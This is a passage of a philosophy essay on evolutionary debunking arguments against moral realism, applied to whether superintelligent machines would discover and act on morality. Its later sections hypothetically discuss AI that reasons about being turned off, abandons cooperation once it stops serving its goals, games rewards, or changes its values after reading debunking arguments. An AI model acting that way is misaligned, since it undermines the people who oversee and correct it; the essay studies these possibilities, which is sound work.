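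### Vavova's dilemma

She distinguishes two rules that a debunker might use. Under the first, we should give up a belief if we have no good independent reason to think it true. Almost no belief would survive this rule, since even eyesight fails such a test, as Schafer had pointed out. Under the second, we should give up a belief if we have good reason to think it mistaken. This rule is much more plausible, but it requires the debunker to produce evidence of error.

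The debunker has to claim that true moral beliefs and adaptive ones differ. Most of us agree, but partly for moral reasons. For example, it may once have been adaptive to distrust people who looked different, and we think it wrong to discriminate against them. If we may use moral beliefs like this one, we may also use the belief that pain is bad, and with enough such beliefs we can correct the mistakes evolution caused. If we may not use any, we can't tell whether the true beliefs and the adaptive ones differ. Vavova compares this to being asked whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing, without being told anything about what is in either.

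This develops Schafer's point that we can examine our normative faculties while either relying on our normative beliefs or setting them aside. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova later restated the debunker's argument without assuming realism. Anyone who thinks morality involves more than spreading one's genes accepts the premise about true and adaptive beliefs. Many anti-realists think this, so the argument would threaten them too if it worked.

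Koon holds that we can learn we are bad at judging a subject without knowing anything about it. A child hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she can reliably tell when one is present, and he says no. She now has good reason to distrust her judgement about these fields, even though she doesn't know what they are. Similarly, a man who learns that swindlers used a microchip to implant all his beliefs about such fields should give those beliefs up, and he can do so without assuming anything about what the fields are like.

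The father's answer is evidence only because the child reasonably thinks her father knows something about the subject, and nobody outside morality can give us such testimony. The microchip is a better comparison. A defender of Vavova could say that the swindlers might have implanted true beliefs by luck, so the man must be assuming something about the fields. Koon replies that the man only has to suspend judgement, which means giving this possibility no more weight than any other. But this is a way of assigning probabilities in ignorance, which Vavova would call controversial. She also thinks an argument that relies on it needs no evolutionary premise, because we could use it to attack almost any set of beliefs.

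Koon does add an evolutionary premise, that our moral instincts are partly the result of chance. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated, while groups of females dominate the more peaceful bonobos. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes this difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food on the north bank of the Congo but were absent from the south bank, where bonobos live. If such a small difference can change so much, our own instincts might easily have been different.

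Schafer, however, thinks that evolution tends to produce similar moral faculties from a wide range of starting points. He and Koon may both be partly right, since selection could reliably produce tendencies to care for offspring and return favours, while tendencies involving aggression and rank depend on local accidents. In that case Koon's argument would give us more reason to doubt our views about hierarchy than our view that suffering matters.

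Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking’s Debunkers*, defends Street differently. He says she can suspend judgement about whether the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones, because realists already believe that they do. She needs only to show that this belief, together with realism, undermines itself. A realist could avoid this result by holding that whatever is most adaptive is right, but hardly anyone wants to say that.

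This rightly draws on the realist's own beliefs, but only on some of them. Realists who think that racism was adaptive and wrong also think that caring for children was adaptive and right. If Street may rely on the first belief, it is hard to see why realists may not keep the second, and then they can correct themselves as Vavova describes.

Katzke also argues that constructivists can accept that true and adaptive beliefs may differ without worrying about evolution's influence. Katzke gives the same reason as Street, that on the constructivist view moral truth depends on the attitudes that evolution helped to produce. This is a good reason to think that Vavova's restated argument applies less easily to constructivists than to realists. But it assumes constructivism, and Berker asked how anyone knows that constructivism is true.

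### What realism leaves unexplained

Schafer ends his later chapter by conceding that debunkers have found a real weakness in realism. He thinks the unexplained link behind the charge of coincidence doesn't justify scepticism, but it limits how satisfyingly realists can explain our reliability. Identifying moral facts with natural ones would help only if the identity also explained why the moral facts are as they are.

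In 2010 Schafer said it wasn't obvious that anti-realists could do better. He now thinks they do in this respect. They still rely on some unexplained principle about how attitudes fix what is valuable, but the principle makes it part of the nature of value that our attitudes are a fairly good guide to it. He notes that even Thomas Nagel, a realist, didn't believe that the truth about how to live could be far beyond our ability to discover.

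This counts in favour of anti-realism, though it is only one of many considerations in choosing a theory. Schafer thinks it may make anti-realism more attractive than Street's argument does, because we no longer have to choose between scepticism and a view as extreme as hers. We can consider views in between and compare how much each explains. Street's view explains why Ann is mostly right about her own reasons, but not why she should be right about Bob's. A view that tied value to attitudes they both share would explain more, although it would have to account for cases where their attitudes differ.

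## What does this mean for the claim that intelligent machines would discover morality?

Some people expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. If so, its designers could worry less about which goals they give it. The orthogonality thesis conflicts with this expectation. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a machine that only wants there to be as many paperclips as possible could be far more intelligent than any human.

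By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows a few exceptions to his thesis. For example, a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how easy they would be to build.

### The realist's objection

A moral realist can object with an argument that Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, credits to Olle Häggström, who discusses moral realism as one of several challenges to Bostrom in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). It has three premises:

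- Realism: some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are.
- Discovery: a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
- Motivation: knowing them would move the agent to act on them.

Realists such as David Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau accept the realism premise. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) support something close to the discovery premise. They argue that since humans can reflect on their goals and gain ethical insight, we should expect an intellect far beyond ours to be able to do so too. They read Kant as holding that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, a view that includes the motivation premise.

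Fewer philosophers hold the whole set. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism, roughly the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be required has some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

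### If Street is right

Schafer does not appear to have applied his argument to the orthogonality thesis, and Street's argument is about humans, so we have to infer what either argument implies for machines.

If Street is right, the realism premise loses its support. Someone could keep the premise by accepting scepticism, but then they could not tell whether a machine had discovered the moral truth or merely believed it had.

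Street's dilemma can arise from influences other than evolution, and training looks like one of them. A machine may therefore face the same scepticism even though natural selection did not shape it. Suppose a company rewards a model for answers that human raters like. The raters' approval and the text the model learned from can explain why it calls cruelty wrong, whether or not cruelty is wrong. If natural selection misled the raters, the model will tend to learn their mistakes.

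Street's own constructivism gives even less reason to hope that intelligent machines would discover morality. If machines can have evaluative standpoints, a consistent paperclip maximiser could have conclusive reason to turn people into paperclips, just as her consistent Caligula could have conclusive reason to torture them. Such a machine would find nothing wrong with its plan, however well it reasoned about what it had reason to do.

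Other anti-realists can avoid this result by tying moral truth to human attitudes. A machine could then discover morality by studying people, but it would not have to care about what it found.

### If Schafer is right

If Schafer's defence works, realists can go on trusting their moral beliefs. But it doesn't follow that any sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share them.

Schafer's defence relies partly on an initial entitlement to trust one's own basic faculties. Suppose engineers build a machine with a basic disposition to judge that paperclips matter and suffering does not. If machines can have such entitlements, this one would start with the same entitlement we do. If it used its own normative beliefs to check its normative faculties, they would look reliable, and if it set those beliefs aside, it would have nothing to check the faculties against. So the machine and its engineers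 could both be entitled to trust their faculties, although they could not both be right about suffering. Schafer can accept this, because he is explaining when moral beliefs are justified, not promising that every justified thinker will reach the truth.

Schafer also thinks that selection tends to give creatures like us similar moral faculties. In a note to *Evolution and Normative Scepticism*, he cites work by Robert Axelrod and Richard Joyce on how evolutionary pressures favour strategies with a reasonable amount of reciprocity. A machine has no such history, though it might learn to return favours if it had to deal repeatedly with others as powerful as itself. But Armstrong (2013) points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that a machine skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once this no longer served its purpose.

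Schafer also concedes that our ancestors could have developed faculties that ignored suffering and reciprocity, and he sees evolution as the main obstacle to this. That obstacle largely disappears for a machine, because its designers can keep it running whether or not it responds to suffering or reciprocity.

### Could a better reasoner correct its biases?

A realist can reply that a machine's starting point matters little if it reasons well enough. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes several ways a superintelligence (a system better than every human at the relevant tasks) could improve on human moral thinking. People's moral judgements vary with the wording of a question, and people resist changing a moral framework they have adopted. A superintelligence could adjust for these effects, compare many moral theories at once and search a complete record of its own reasoning for inconsistencies.

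Some of this is convincing. If someone approves of a policy described as saving 200 people out of 600, and rejects the same policy described as letting 400 die, at least one judgement is mistaken. A machine could detect the inconsistency without identifying which judgement is wrong. But it would need another normative judgement to decide which one to give up. A consistent paperclip maximiser would have no inconsistency to find. To correct a bias towards one's own group, a machine would have to judge that group membership doesn't matter in itself, and Street's reply about contaminated reflection applies to that judgement too.

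Lu also suggests that a superintelligence could calibrate itself against large amounts of data, including results from moral psychology. But those results record what people judge to be right, so more of them would make a machine better at predicting our judgements. It would still need some other way to decide which of those judgements were biased.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral discovery with mathematics, where a proof is correct whether a human or a machine finds it. She thinks that if moral truths are real in the same sense, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. But humans and machines can agree on what counts as a proof before they know whether a theorem is true. Ethics has no equally settled test, and Sekatskaya leaves open how anyone discovers objective values.

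Schafer gives a more useful condition in another note, where he takes up an idea from the philosopher David Copp. Our basic normative faculties must get us close enough to the truth for reasoning and reflection to take us the rest of the way. If that is right, better reasoning would help a machine that started close enough.

A machine trained on human writing might well meet this condition. If Schafer is right about us, it would begin with roughly sound moral judgements and might then correct them further than any human has. I think this is the best case for the discovery premise, but this case depends on what people taught the machine. An equally intelligent machine with a very different starting point might never discover morality.

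### Would moral knowledge move a machine to act?

Neither Street nor Schafer gives us a reason to accept the motivation premise. Schafer defends the reliability of our judgements, not their power to motivate. Street's adaptive link account would explain why moral judgements tend to motivate humans, but it gives us no reason to expect the same of every intelligent thing.

Bostrom notes that Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate would support the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he says, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might never acquire those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them must be moved to act accordingly, he says a machine could be excellent at planning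 but lack whatever faculty such understanding requires.

An online essay, *the domain of orthogonality*, argues against Bostrom that if moral truths are self-motivating, they would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also says that the strongest forms of moral realism would contradict Bostrom's thesis. This is right about a realist who thinks high intelligence guarantees moral understanding. But Bostrom's point is that it may not, so the realist first needs an argument that intelligent machines would discover moral truths before self-motivation can help.

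Dung reaches a similar result by considering amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but feel no motivation to act on it. An amoralist could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice. Strict internalists say that such a person isn't sincerely making moral judgements, perhaps because she lacks the relevant concepts. They can say the same about a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but, as Dung says, this is not comforting. Strict internalism makes the motivation premise true only by requiring more of moral knowledge, which makes the discovery premise harder to defend.

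Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh that motivation. A machine might not be normal or rational in the required way. Sekatskaya also denies that recognising an obligation forces anyone to fulfil it, since free agents can do wrong.

Armstrong sets moral realism aside, because philosophers disagree about what it means and no experiment can currently settle the matter, and asks which goals someone could build into a machine. If every superintelligence ended up with the same morality, designers with immoral goals would fail to build one that shared those goals, even if they expected this and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong thinks such a failure is very unlikely.

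He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The second machine would ask the oracle which action would produce the most paperclips, and then take that action. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with the same goal. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis therefore has to say that nobody could build such an oracle.

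To predict how people will react to a plan, the oracle needs to know what they believe is right, which it can know without knowing whether their beliefs are true. A realist might argue that the oracle would refuse to help because it would know that helping was wrong, but its skill at prediction doesn't seem to guarantee that it would know this.

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense. They object to its use in arguments that AI could wipe out humanity, because they think a machine would need a more general intelligence to be that dangerous. They imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. To become a threat, it would have to think beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They see no good reason why a system that can think this could not also think that some things matter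 more than winning at Go.

Dung replies that the machine could have this thought and still have no motive to change its goal, because it would then probably get less of what it currently wants. Müller and Cannon can point out that humans revise their goals on reflection and act on the new ones. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives such as hunger, which nobody revises. This isn't very persuasive, because people sometimes starve themselves for a cause.

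Dung's other answer is better, and it draws on reinforcement learning, in which developers specify a reward and train a system to obtain as much of it as possible. The same methods can make a system very good at pursuing sensible or pointless rewards, and some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points. Dung admits it is an open question whether training with just any reward could produce abilities as broad as a superintelligence's.

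The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, highly intelligent machines would tend to become moral by default, though not necessarily. His claim is about how learning works, and it could be true even if moral realism were false.

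### Machines that respond to debunking arguments

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply debunking arguments to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on suitable values. If the most ambitious of these arguments worked, we could not even make a reasonable guess about which values were suitable. Telling a machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not help, because this instruction relies on a normative judgement that the same argument attacks. Dale and Saad doubt that anti-realism would reliably avoid the problem. Like Berker, they think constructivism may be open to debunking.

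They also warn that an AI system might change its values after encountering a debunking argument, even an unsound one. Developers could try to keep such arguments from it, but the premises are scattered through large bodies of text. A system that noticed the gap might conclude that its developers had hidden the arguments because those arguments justified changing its values. Training it to accept only good debunking arguments is also risky. A system might learn to reject favouritism towards our own species because it comes from tribal instincts, and then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

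This danger exists only if a machine's moral reasoning can change its goals. If it can't, a debunking argument might change what the machine says about right and wrong without changing what it does, but better moral reasoning wouldn't improve its behaviour either. Evidence that a machine's goals do respond to moral argument would therefore make it more plausible both that the machine could reason its way to better values and that a bad argument could lead it to abandon good ones.
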